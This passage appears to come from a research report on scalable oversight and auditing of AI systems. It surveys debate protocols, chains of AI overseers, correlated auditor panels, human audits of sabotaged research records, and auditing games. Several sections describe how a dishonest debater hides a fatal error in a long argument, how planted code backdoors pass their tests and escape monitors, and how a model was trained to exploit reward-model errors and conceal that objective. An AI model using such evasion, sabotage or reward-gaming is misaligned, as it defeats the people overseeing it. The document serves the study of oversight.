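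Debate depends on several assumptions. The first is Irving and colleagues' central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they say that only experiments can show where it holds. The judge also has to decide the final point correctly, which people may fail to do if they already believe something false. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, found that people who researched an AI system's answers online became more confident in those answers even when the answers were wrong. Finally, the debaters have to compete and not collude, and they need evidence that neither can fake. For example, a debate about whether the laboratory's agents ran one experiment or fifty is useless without a reliable log.

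### Errors hidden in long arguments

The theorem also assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Real debaters don't, and a dishonest one can exploit those limits. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), tested debate on physics questions with human debaters and judges, and fixed several problems by changing the rules. To deal with ambiguous wording, for instance, they let a debater question a saved copy of its opponent that does not know which part of the argument is now in dispute. They found no fix for what they call obfuscated arguments, in which the dishonest debater builds a long argument with a fatal error that neither side can locate.

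The 600-digit number gives a simple example. Fast tests can show that a number has factors without finding them. Suppose Alice claims that the number is prime, and Bob knows from such a test that she is wrong. Alice divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that each range contains none. At least one of these claims is false, but Bob would have to factor the number to know which one. He picks a range at random, Alice divides it again, and the judge's final check almost certainly finds no factor, so Alice wins even though her original claim is false.

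Barnes and Christiano think a judge could learn to spot this trick, but they found that debaters could do something similar with every physics question they studied. The dishonest debater picks a plausible subclaim that is probably true if its answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if its answer is wrong. It argues that the subclaim supports its answer, then defends the subclaim in the same way. After many repetitions, it has probably assumed several falsehoods, from which it can argue for almost anything. It may not know which of its assumptions are false.

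Such an argument looks much like an honest one to the judge, because almost every step in it is correct. If one step in 10,000 is wrong, a judge who checks steps at random has to examine nearly all of them to be confident of finding the error, like the inspector looking for one sabotaged experiment.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in a class called MA. These are roughly the conclusions with a written proof that a checker could verify directly with the help of random numbers, so debate loses most of its theoretical advantage over certificates. They also believe that experts are justified in being 90% confident of an answer far more often than they can write an argument that a layperson could check step by step. An expert's confidence often rests on experience, which is hard to put into steps.

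A debater can search for an error more easily if its opponent has to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) takes this approach. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that a short computation for an AI may be far too long to write out in such steps.

### Prover-estimator debate

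Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 2025 protocol keeps the debate short without asking the honest side to find the hidden error. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into a few subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each one is to be true. Alice then chooses one of his estimates, says whether it is too high, too low or about right, and splits that subclaim in turn. After a fixed number of rounds, a human judges the last small claim. Alice gains points in proportion to Bob's error if she named the right direction, and loses points if she named the wrong one. The scoring in earlier rounds has no human verdict to use, so it compares Bob's estimate for a claim with what his estimates for its parts imply.

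In the factoring example, suppose Alice divides the possible values of the smallest factor into four ranges and claims that each is empty. Bob knows that exactly one of these claims is false but not which one, so he gives each a 75% chance of being true. If Alice says that 75% is too low for one of them, she gains 0.25 in three cases out of four and loses 0.75 in the fourth, for an average of zero. Saying that it is too high also averages zero. To gain on average, she would have to know where the factor is, so hiding the error from Bob no longer helps her if she can't find it either.

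Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can win against any estimator if it can split its claim into subclaims that it can answer and that support the conclusion robustly. They also prove that for every dishonest prover there is an estimator that can win on average without using too much more computing power than the prover. Three of them found and corrected an error in the main theorem of an earlier version of the paper, which was caused by how that version defined robustness.

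The robustness condition, called stability, limits how much small errors in the subclaims can change the conclusion. Suppose 200 of 300 studies find that a drug works. About 50 of those 200 studies, or a quarter, would have to be flawed to overturn the majority. If each has at most a 1% chance of being flawed, the chance of a wrong majority is at most 4%, even if the flaws tend to occur together. A chain of 300 steps that must all be correct is much less stable. If each step has an independent 1% chance of error, the chain has a 95% chance of containing at least one error.

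If an honest prover can find only unstable arguments, the protocol rejects them because it cannot distinguish them from dishonest ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe this as erring on the side of safety, but in an audit, every sound argument the protocol rejects is a false alarm. The researchers suggest that debaters might supply Lean proofs for mathematical subclaims and debate the less exact ones.

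The protocol has other limitations. Each round can contain only a few subclaims, because the bound on Bob's computation grows roughly eightfold with each one added. The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, so the judge can still be wrong about any particular one. A developer who uses thousands of debates to train a model may be able to accept that, but an auditor usually has to reach a conclusion about a single system. Finally, the proof shows that a good estimator exists, but not how to train it. The proof's procedure for constructing Bob's strategy needs the true answers, which the debate is supposed to find.

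### Chains of overseers

These theorems describe what an ideal checker could do. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how well existing models oversee stronger ones by having them play against each other. In each game, a "Guard" tries to catch or contain a "Houdini". The researchers rated the players with Elo scores, which come from chess. If the Guard's rating is G and the Houdini's is H, the Guard wins with probability

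1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

Equal players each win half the time. A Guard rated 400 points below its opponent wins one game in 11, or about 9%.

A model can be good at one role and poor at another, so each model has separate ratings as Guard and Houdini in each game. Engels and colleagues compared these ratings with the model's general ability, as measured by Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers. They expected skill at a game to stay flat until a model is able enough to play, then rise in a straight line with general ability, and eventually level off. The key question for oversight is whether Guard ratings rise faster than Houdini ratings as general ability increases.

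They used four games:

- In Mafia, a group of villagers tries to identify a hidden enemy through discussion and voting.
- In Debate, the Guard is a judge who reads an argument between two models and decides which is right.
- In Backdoor Code, the Houdini hides a fault in a program. The program must still pass its original tests, and the Guard must not flag it.
- In Wargames, a fictional AI tries to escape from a company while another AI monitors it, and a third model narrates what happens.

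In Debate, better judges won more often, but better debaters were no harder to judge. In Backdoor Code, the Houdinis improved faster than the Guards, mainly because more of their backdoors worked as intended. Working backdoors from stronger models were no more likely to escape detection.

A developer might try to oversee a much stronger model through a chain of models. A trusted model oversees one that is slightly stronger, and if that succeeds, the second model becomes the trusted overseer of a third. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. Every step has to succeed, so they multiply the steps' probabilities of success. The table below applies their formula to a total gap of 400 points in general ability, assuming that skill as overseer and skill as the model being overseen both rise point for point with general ability.

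| Steps in the chain | Success if neither role has an advantage | Success if Guards have a 400-point advantage at equal ability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 50% |
| 2 | 5.8% | 58% |
| 3 | 3.2% | 56% |
| 4 | 1.7% | 52% |

Adding a step to the chain makes each gap smaller but creates another chance to fail. A chain is worse than a single step if neither role has an advantage, but it can help if the game favours the Guard, especially across a large gap. With the same 400-point advantage and a total gap of 1,000 points, the success rate rises from 3% with one step to 25% with five.

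Engels and colleagues estimated success rates at a general gap of 400 points, using lines fitted to the real games and the best number of steps for each. The rates were 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames, and they fell further at larger gaps. The Debate rate is close to the 50% a judge would get by tossing a coin. The other three rates would be far too low for a safety system.

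The games leave out much of what would determine the result of a real audit. Engels and colleagues prompted the Houdinis to misbehave, and a model told to act as if it wants to escape may behave differently from one that does want to. Their backdoors were simpler than real attacks, which may spread across several files. They also estimated the results of a full chain without running one. Those estimates assume that the fitted lines continue and that each step is independent, but a mistake at one step might make later mistakes more or less likely. Since every Mafia game has a hidden enemy and every wargame has an AI trying to escape, the results do not show how often a Guard would accuse a well-behaved system.

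An overseer may also have advantages that these games don't provide, such as logs of everything the stronger system did or a view of its internal computation. The percentages are better read as a warning that adding overseers does not by itself close a gap in ability than as forecasts for any particular audit.

### Why nine auditors can amount to two

A developer could also have several AI auditors examine the same work in parallel. If each misses 20% of faults and they err independently, two auditors will both miss 4% of faults, and three will all miss 0.8%. But models trained on similar data with similar methods probably do not err independently, and a formula from survey statistics gives an estimate of how much this reduces the benefit of adding auditors.

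Let p be the chance that an auditor misses a fault. Score each auditor 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch, so that each score has a variance of p(1 − p). Let ρ be the correlation between any two auditors' scores. It is 0 if they miss independently and 1 if they always miss the same faults. The average score of n auditors then has the variance

(p(1 − p)/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

The extra factor, 1 + (n − 1)ρ, comes from the n(n − 1) pairings of one auditor with another. If the auditors were independent, a panel of size n_eff would have a variance of p(1 − p)/n_eff. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent auditors to which the panel is equivalent:

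n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured an average correlation of 0.391 among nine models that judged whether one sentence follows from another. The formula gives n_eff = 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 independent judges. As n grows, n_eff approaches 1/ρ, so even an unlimited number of judges with this correlation would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6 independent ones. The correlation among auditors could be higher or lower, but panels on other tasks have shown similar losses. Ten judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), and 21 were equivalent to about 2.6 in *SynthAVE* (2026).

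### What extra copies cannot catch

The effective number of auditors describes how much their average verdict varies. It does not give the chance that all of them miss the same fault, which is what an inspector most wants to know. Ghanem and Al-Bander estimate that chance with a model that reliability engineers use for backup equipment. With probability γ, a fault exploits a weakness that all the auditors share, and they all miss it. Otherwise, each auditor misses it independently with probability q. One auditor therefore misses a fault with probability

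p = γ + (1 − γ)q,

and k auditors all miss it with probability

γ + (1 − γ)q^k.

Adding auditors shrinks q^k towards zero but leaves γ unchanged, so the chance of a missed fault cannot fall below γ. In the table, each auditor misses 20% of faults. The last column assumes that half of those misses have a common cause, so γ is 10%.

| Auditors | All miss, if independent | All miss, with common causes |
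|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% |
| 10 | under 0.001% | 10.0% |

If 100 of the laboratory's 10,000 pieces are faulty, about ten of them get past every auditor, no matter how many auditors there are. Adding auditors can also increase false alarms. If each auditor wrongly flags 5% of sound pieces, independently of the others, and the inspector follows up every piece that at least one auditor flags, then with ten auditors the inspector follows up about 40% of the sound pieces.

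Adding one different auditor can catch more faults than adding many copies of the same one. Suppose the laboratory adds to one of these auditors a weaker one that misses 40% of faults but shares none of its weaknesses. Together they miss 0.2 × 0.4, or 8%, which is below the 10% that any number of copies would miss. This calculation assumes complete independence, which is hard to achieve. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 separately written versions of a program failed together far more often than independence predicts. Some inputs are harder than others, so auditors can miss the same faults even when they have no components in common.

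For the same reason, correlation between pairs of auditors does not reveal how large γ is. Ghanem and Al-Bander consider auditors that each miss 10% of faults, with a correlation of about 0.44, at which nine auditors are worth two independent ones. If shared weaknesses explain all of the correlation, nine auditors together miss 4.64% of faults, and adding more barely helps. If faults instead vary smoothly in difficulty, nine auditors miss only 0.94%, and adding more keeps lowering the miss rate. Tests of one or two auditors cannot distinguish the two cases. With three auditors, the miss rates are 4.65% and 3.20% respectively, so researchers who want to measure γ have to test panels of at least three on known faults.

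An auditor can also share weaknesses with the system it audits. The faults that reach an audit are those the auditee missed, and a related model is likely to miss many of them too. Ghanem and Al-Bander give an example in which auditor and auditee each miss 10% of faults, and 90% of those misses have a common cause. The auditor catches 90% of faults in general, but only about 10% of the ones the auditee missed. They assumed the common-cause share rather than measuring it, but the example shows why an auditor's average detection rate can be a poor guide to how many additional faults it will catch.

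Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore recommend that the most important checks use ordinary programs with fixed rules, which share no training data or model with the auditee. Such a program can confirm that an invoice matches an order, or that nobody has altered a log, but it checks only what its programmers wrote it to check. It can also share a source of data with the AI auditors. If the software that delivers the laboratory's logs cuts off the end of every file, the program and the models will all miss the entries that were there.

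## Experiments on human reviewers, with and without AI help

The miss rates in those models of auditing panels are mostly assumptions. Researchers have measured some of them for human reviewers by giving people work with known faults. A reviewer who misses a fault may have run out of time, lacked the knowledge to recognise it, or believed an AI system that reported no faults. An inspectorate needs to know the cause, because a longer audit does little for a reviewer who trusts the AI's wrong verdict.

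### Ninety minutes with a research record

The experiment closest to the laboratory with 10,000 pieces comes mainly from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) asked 25 people to audit 22 records of AI safety experiments. Ten records were honest attempts to answer a research question, and the other 12 contained planted faults that changed the main conclusion. Three to six people audited each record, for a total of 104 audits.

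Each record that the auditors received contained the research question, the final report, the code and results, and a log of file changes and commands. In 93 of the audits they also had two reports about the record written by Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, and in the other 11 they had one. They could consult other AI agents, rerun the code and run new experiments at no cost to themselves. They had 90 minutes, not counting time when agents or experiments ran unattended. They knew that each record had a 50% chance of containing deliberate faults. For each one, they estimated the probability that it did and made five guesses about what was wrong and how to fix it.

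After 90 minutes, the median estimate was 54% for the faulty records and 40% for the sound ones. The AUROC was 0.59, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.37 to 0.77, so the auditors may have done no better than chance, although the interval also includes values at which an audit would be fairly useful. With a threshold of 50%, they flagged 55% of the faulty records and 35% of the sound ones. At those rates, if only 1% of records were faulty, fewer than 2% of flags would be correct. With a threshold of 30%, they flagged 82% of the faulty records and 73% of the sound ones. Answering "50%" every time would have given a slightly smaller average squared error than the auditors' estimates did.

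A flag is more useful if the auditor can say what is wrong. The 12 faulty records contained 33 planted faults, and Shenoy and colleagues classed 17 of them as major, meaning that nobody could recover the right conclusion without correcting them. Auditors had 155 chances to identify a fault, counting each fault once for every auditor who encountered it. In 27 cases, or 17%, the auditor described the fault precisely enough that the proposed fix would have resolved it. In another 14 the description was partly right, and in the remaining 114 the auditor missed the fault. The section on sampling uses this 17% as an inspector's sensitivity.

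Auditors who found one fault could still miss others. In one record, four of five auditors fully identified a major fault and the fifth partly identified it, but none noticed the other two major faults. In 32 of the 55 audits of faulty records, the auditor did not identify any major fault, even partially.

The auditors had a harder task than an inspector who only wants to know whether a conclusion is right, because they had to tell deliberate faults from honest mistakes. The sound records also contained dead ends and questionable choices. This may explain part of the low AUROC, but it does not explain the 17%, because auditors got credit for describing a fault correctly whatever probability they gave it.

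One researcher produced all the records, both faulty and sound, so the results may depend on that person's habits. Shenoy and colleagues chose the ten research questions partly because they were feasible, not as a sample of AI research in general. They did not pay auditors for finding faults. They describe the results as a calibration point, not a reliable way to estimate the full range of faults that a saboteur might plant.

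### More time and more auditors

Lack of time does not seem to explain most of these misses. The AUROC was 0.51 after 30 minutes, 0.56 after 60 and 0.59 after 90, but the 95% interval for the overall change runs from −0.13 to 0.24. The number of fully identified faults rose from 22 to 27 in the second half-hour and did not rise in the third. Auditors also abandoned correct answers. Only 13 of the 22 full identifications at 30 minutes were still complete at 90 minutes, although inconsistent grading could explain some of the drop.

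Still, 90 minutes is a thirtieth of the 45 hours that Bodkin and colleagues budget for each audit in their pilot, so a much longer audit might find much more. Naito cites a study of patent examiners that suggests time matters. Examiners have fewer hours for each application after a promotion. The study found that they then searched less and granted more patents, and that the patents they granted were less likely to be valid.

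Using more auditors improved scores more than giving one auditor more time. Shenoy and colleagues gave 1 point for fully identifying a fault and half a point for partially identifying it, then averaged the scores over all 33 faults. A single auditor scored 21.9%. Taking the better answer from two auditors raised the score to 33.9%, and pooling the answers of everyone who had seen a record raised it to 47.0%. On the major faults, three reports written after 30 minutes together scored 39.0%, compared with 25.2% for one report written after 90 minutes. The comparison is retrospective, since every auditor knew that they had 90 minutes, but an inspectorate could easily test the finding.

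These figures also give a rough idea of how much the auditors' misses overlapped. If each auditor had an independent 17% chance of fully identifying each fault, groups of this size would have fully identified nearly 60% of the faults. The real groups fully identified 14 of the 33, or 42%. For 16 of the faults, no human auditor made even a partial identification. As in the model of shared weaknesses, this overlap could mean that auditors have the same blind spots or only that some faults are harder than others.

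Pooling scores assume that somebody can pick out the right diagnoses. On the faulty records, about three-quarters of the auditors' suggested fixes matched no planted fault. The auditors' median confidence was 30% for suggestions that matched a fault and 20% for those that did not, so it was little help in choosing between them. An inspector with pooled reports would have to test the suggestions, and many of the tests would not find a fault.

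### AI auditors on the same records

Shenoy and colleagues also had nine AI models each write two reports per record, using different prompts. The strongest models scored higher than the people, as the table shows for GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

| Auditor | AUROC | Faults fully identified | Score with half credit | Score for two reports pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans with AI help | 0.59 | 17.4% | 21.9% | 33.9% |
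| GPT-6 Astra | 0.74 | 25.8% | 32.6% | 42.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.73 | 31.8% | 37.1% | 45.5% |

These differences are uncertain because there were only ten experiments. The 95% intervals for the gap between the models and the humans include zero, narrowly for identification and more clearly for AUROC. The researchers repeatedly drew new sets of ten experiments from the originals and recalculated the scores. Astra, Fable 5.1 and the older GPT-5.6 Sol each beat the humans on identification in at least 94% of these draws, and on AUROC in 73% to 95%.

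The human and AI auditors also worked under different conditions. Only the humans could run experiments, and only they learned the truth after each audit. But they could use only models released by June 2026, before Astra and Fable 5.1 existed. The researchers had developed the AI auditors' prompts on four of the ten experiments, which could have inflated the AI auditors' scores, although they still scored higher than the humans with those four excluded.

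Comparing the human auditors with the Opus 4.8 reports tests more directly what the people added. With half credit for partial answers, a single Opus 4.8 report scored 27.9% on the major faults, while the auditors, who could read such reports before writing their own, scored 25.2%. Taking the better answers from the two Opus 4.8 reports gave a score of 38.2%. The auditors therefore seem not to have used some correct diagnoses in the reports they were given. Only 21 of the 93 later submissions mentioned the supplied reports when describing which tools had been useful.

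People fully identified one fault that no AI auditor noticed even partially, while GPT-5.6 Sol fully identified two that no person noticed. But missing different faults did not make up for the large gap in ability between people and models. One human report and one from Fable 5.1 together scored 52.0% on the major faults, while two reports from Fable 5.1 scored 55.9%. Even when all human and AI reports were pooled, 13 of the 33 faults were not fully identified, including five major faults that no person or AI had noticed at all.

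### Where expertise runs out

Shenoy and colleagues think auditors with more AI safety research experience might do significantly better, but their data are inconclusive. Among the fifteen auditors who answered a questionnaire about their background, experience had no clear relationship with performance. Auditors didn't improve with practice either, though many completed only a few audits.

Recchia and colleagues recruited 192 people online who lacked expertise and asked them to choose between two answers to questions about medicine, contract law, the law of evidence and Lojban, an invented language. Unaided, the participants were right 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. After questioning an AI model, they were right 71% of the time, but they would have reached 75% by accepting the model's own answer every time.

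In a second study, 106 freelancers each researched 48 such questions online, for about 20 minutes per question. This time they saw an AI answer with its reasoning, and again the AI was right on 75% of the questions. Half of the freelancers also received a list of things to look up, written by the same model. Experts confirmed that when the AI's answer was wrong, at least one item on the list was likely to point a non-expert in a useful direction. The group with the list was right 73% of the time and the group without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Neither group did better than they would have by always accepting the AI's answer, so the online research did not make up for their lack of expertise.

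Experienced professionals struggle as well. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who regularly use coding agents, 13 of whom had been programming for at least seven years. The developers described agent-written code as difficult to review, and some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, as did the interviewers. Interviews cannot show how many faults these developers missed, but they suggest that even experts look for a substitute for reading the code when reading it becomes too hard.

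### Evidence or a verdict

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind looked for ways to use AI help without encouraging people to defer to it. They had people and an AI fact-checker judge the accuracy of 1,918 sentences from answers by the company's Gemini models. The fact-checker searched the web, quoted evidence, reasoned about it and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, took the most common verdict, and measured its confidence as the share of valid runs that agreed with that verdict. The fact-checker's verdicts matched those of high-quality human raters 87.7% of the time. People recruited online matched those raters 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% by majority vote.

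The AI fact-checker was much less accurate when its confidence was low. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the human majority. Jain and colleagues therefore used the human verdicts for those sentences and the AI's for the rest, which raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The improvement was modest, a net gain of about 30 correct verdicts, because people decided only 15% of the cases. The researchers also chose the 62% threshold because it did well on these same sentences, which probably inflates the result a little. The method requires that the AI's confidence be a good guide to its accuracy, and that people's accuracy fall less steeply than the AI's on the cases where its confidence is low.

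The researchers then tested whether the fact-checker could help people with the sentences it was unsure about. They divided raters, some of whom had taken part in the first experiment, into ten groups of about 72 and showed each group a different part of the fact-checker's output, or none of it. When the fact-checker was right, raters who saw its evidence, reasoning and verdict were right 86% of the time, compared with 71.3% for unaided raters. When the fact-checker was wrong, they did significantly worse than unaided raters. The two effects roughly cancelled out, so this help produced no significant gain in accuracy.

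Showing only the search results and quoted evidence worked better. Raters' accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% when the fact-checker was right, and did not fall when it was wrong (64.0%, against 61.5% without help). A quotation can still be useful when an AI draws the wrong conclusion from it. Raters who see no verdict also have to reach their own, which gives them more reason to read the quotation.

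Jain and colleagues reached 91.3% overall accuracy by combining the AI's more confident verdicts with majority votes by raters who had seen the evidence. Practice may explain part of this, since people from earlier rounds could take part again. By a later round, unaided raters had improved from 75.1% to 82.7%, and combining their votes with the AI's verdicts gave 90.3%. Seeing the evidence no longer helped these practised raters, and seeing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than they were without help.

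*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser on a person's behalf and lists its steps with screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. In the first, participants had the agent work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of those ten, the agent could not find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it, and only three of the participants in those attempts noticed.

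The second study compared three ways of summarising what the agent had done. Participants recognised wrong answers 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% of the time with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each summary design was tested on different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. People who accepted wrong answers often said the process looked reasonable.

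For the third study, the researchers linked the checklist to the full record. Each participant judged four answers with this new display and four with the standard one, and half of the answers were wrong. Participants made 35 of 48 judgements correctly (73%) with the standard display and 37 of 48 (77%) with the new one. They took an average of 230 seconds to correctly reject an answer with the new display, compared with 271 with the standard one. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the standard one.

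The study may have been too small to detect a moderate gain in accuracy. The interval for the overall rise in confidence includes zero, and the interval for confidence in wrongly accepted answers only just excludes it. Still, a rise in false confidence is plausible, because the checklist relied on the agent's own account and showed a green tick beside any requirement the agent wrongly recorded as met. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that these ticks may have contributed.

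*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study of 36 people overseeing a coding agent, with a similar result. The participants felt confident but missed faults that caused no obvious failure, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of particular problems. A test that would pass whether or not a suspected fault existed makes a reviewer more confident without providing evidence that the fault is absent.

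AI recommendations sometimes help reviewers. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) describes an assistant for checking the documents behind default judgments, which courts can issue when a defendant does not respond. On six of seven legal requirements, people with the assistant found at least as large a share of the defects as people without it. On all seven, the share of their flags that were correct was at least as high. They sometimes relied on the assistant too much but still caught most of its mistakes. This task probably suits AI help unusually well because a reviewer can compare each recommendation with the passage it cites, whereas no single passage shows whether a research conclusion follows from an experiment.

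### Debate and critique

In theory, a debate lets a limited judge reach the right answer because an opponent exposes the liar's mistakes. Experiments with human judges have so far had mixed results. In their first study, Recchia and colleagues tested a simple version of debate by showing half of the participants AI-written arguments for both answers before they questioned the model. The researchers hoped that seeing both sides would weaken confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes.

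Overall, participants who saw both arguments did not improve significantly more than the others. However, they moved less towards the model's answer and were more accurate when the model was wrong. Audits are meant to catch those cases, but the researchers had not planned this comparison in advance, so it needs a new test. The probabilities these participants gave were less accurate on average than the other group's. The other group mostly deferred with high confidence to the model, which worked in this experiment because the model was right three times out of four, but would not work with a less reliable model.

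One of the ten groups in the DeepMind study saw a one-round debate, in which one version of the fact-checker's output argued that a sentence was accurate and another argued that it was not. These raters did about as well as unaided raters, whether the fact-checker was right or wrong. Showing two opposing cases removed both the excessive trust and the benefit that a single case had produced. Jain and colleagues suggest that the raters may have ignored the material.

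*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports a clearer benefit. Human judges were right 41.3% of the time before a debate and 57.6% afterwards, a statistically significant gain, and their most confident judgements after the debate were more reliable than the rest. Comparing judges with their own earlier answers rules out the possibility that they already knew the truth, but it cannot show that debate works better than giving them the same information in another form. On related subtopics, accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, which was not statistically significant.

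Jain and colleagues conclude from earlier experiments that debate helps only when the debaters have information the judge lacks, such as a text the judge cannot read. An inspector examining a developer's system is often in that position. Hearing from a single AI adviser instead can mislead the judge. Recchia and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers assigned an adviser to defend either the right or the wrong answer. Stronger advisers persuaded judges more often, which made the judges less accurate.

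Critique is a simpler form of help, in which an AI points out possible flaws and a person decides which are real. Jain and colleagues summarise results for CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that writes critiques of other models' output. CriticGPT outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone. The human auditors in the Redwood study were in a similar position with their Opus 4.8 reports. In both cases, people had more difficulty recognising good criticism than obtaining it.

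### When faults are rare

Most of these experiments contained far more faults than an inspector would normally see. Half or nearly half of the Redwood records were faulty, and the auditors knew it. Half of the agent's answers in the third Magentic-UI study were wrong, as were a quarter of the AI's answers in Recchia and colleagues' studies. A reviewer who expects every second piece to contain a fault has much more reason to keep looking than an inspector who finds one in a hundred.

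Naito argues from earlier research, without testing it himself, that reviewers check less when errors are rare and miss a disproportionate share of those that remain. He also cites Bainbridge's observation that automation leaves people with the tasks they are worst suited to, such as watching a system that nearly always works and stepping in when it fails in an unfamiliar way. None of the Redwood, DeepMind or Magentic-UI experiments varied the fault rate, so they cannot show the size of the effect for AI research. If the effect is large, the 17% from the Redwood study may be too high for ordinary use. False alarms might also become less common, because a reviewer who expects sound work would probably flag less of it.

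Even if reviewers stayed alert, each fault they caught would cost more as AI errors became rarer. If a careful check costs c, a share p of the work is faulty, and the reviewer notices a share s of the faults, then catching one fault costs c/(sp) on average. If a check costs $100 and the reviewer notices 80% of faults, that is $1,250 when 10% of the work is faulty and $125,000 when 0.1% is. A bonus for each fault found would have to rise in the same way to keep reviewers careful. If a reviewer would need $100 to make up for the extra effort of each careful check, and the bonus is the only reward, it would have to be at least $1,250 in the first case and $125,000 in the second.

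A developer may see those costs as a reason to check less, which could be sensible if the remaining faults are minor and their total is falling. But a lower error rate does not guarantee fewer errors. If the laboratory cut its fault rate from 1% to 0.5% while its output tripled to 30,000 pieces, the number of faulty pieces would rise from 100 to 150. Naito argues that when a single error can cause serious harm, the absolute number of errors should determine how much risk is acceptable.

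An inspectorate could keep its reviewers alert by planting known faults, so that the reviewers regularly find something however rare real faults become. With one planted fault in every 20 pieces, the bonus in the example could stay at $2,500 or less. However, reviewers might improve only at spotting the kinds of fault the inspectorate knows how to plant.

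## Experiments on automated auditors

Researchers can use planted faults to test AI auditors as well as human ones. In the Redwood study, both human and AI auditors checked records of research. In most other experiments on automated auditors, the AI examines a whole model instead and tries to find out how that model misbehaves. The auditor can question the model, and in some experiments it can also search the training data or inspect the model's internal computation.

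### How an auditing game supplies the answer

In an auditing game, researchers plant a fault in an AI system and then check the audit's findings against it. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes an early game that Samuel Marks and his co-authors ran with human auditors.

The planted fault involved reward models, AI systems that imitate human judges by scoring a chatbot's answers during training. The researchers invented 52 mistakes a reward model might make, such as giving high marks to any recipe that contains chocolate. They taught Claude 3.5 Haiku that reward models make these mistakes, and trained it to exploit 47 of them. Haiku then exploited the other five too. The 52 behaviours had nothing in common except that Haiku had learned they earn high scores, so the researchers concluded that it was pursuing high scores in general. They also trained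 it not to admit this.

Four teams investigated the model without knowing this history. After a period of open exploration, the organisers told each team about one of the 52 behaviours and asked what caused it and what else the model did for the same reason. Three teams gave the right cause and identified the 52 mistakes. All three had found the few training documents that described the mistakes, which took one researcher on the fastest team 90 minutes. The fourth team, which had no access to the training data, failed.

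Anthropic warns against drawing strong conclusions from one game with four teams, and adds that a real model's training data may not contain a small set of documents that explains the fault. Still, access to the training data mattered more in this game than any difference in method between the teams. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that black-box access was also not enough to identify deliberately underperforming models in a game run by the UK AI Security Institute.

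Human auditors can play a given auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. An AI agent can start again with no memory of the last attempt, so researchers can run it hundreds of times and compare the results with and without a particular tool.

### One run of an auditing agent

An auditing agent forms a hypothesis, calls a tool to test it, reads the result and revises the hypothesis. Anthropic has published the log of one run, in which a Claude model examined the chatbot with the 52 planted behaviours.

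The agent created a file for its notes and began with simple questions. When it asked about the weather, the chatbot recommended films. When it asked for the capital of France, the chatbot said Paris had a population of 67 million, which the agent noted looked like the figure for the whole country. By turn 31 the agent had hypothesized that training had rewarded the chatbot for irrelevant additions such as film recommendations, voting reminders and population figures. It tested this by asking about other subjects. When it asked about cooking, the chatbot advised putting chocolate in chilli, and when it asked about nutrition, the chatbot recommended bottled water.

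The agent then wrote a report that listed 15 behaviours and attributed them to a reward model designed to promote commercial and political interests. It had observed the behaviours correctly but got the cause wrong. When it resumed work, it wrote down five alternative hypotheses and a list of tools it had not yet tried. At turn 127 it searched the training data for text about bottled water. That search and two more led it to hundreds of references to a fictional Oxford study of errors in reward models. At turn 140 it submitted a new report, which listed 30 behaviours and traced them to the documents that mentioned the study. This explanation was much closer to the truth, although it described the chatbot as imitating the documents rather than seeking high scores.

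Both reports fitted everything the agent had seen in conversation, and only the training data distinguished them. The agent continued until turn 781, but its final account of the cause was worse than its account at turn 140. By the end, it listed 139 behaviours and was 95% confident that the cause was fabricated content spread across many fields of knowledge. The researchers had planted 52 behaviours, so at least 87 of the entries must have been duplicates, ordinary quirks of the model or mistakes.

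### Three agents from 2025

The agent in that log is an investigator, one of three kinds of auditing agent that Anthropic described in July 2025. Under realistic conditions, a single run of the investigator solved the reward-model game 13% of the time. Its main weakness was fixating on early hypotheses. The researchers raised the success rate to 42% by running many copies in parallel and having another agent combine their findings.

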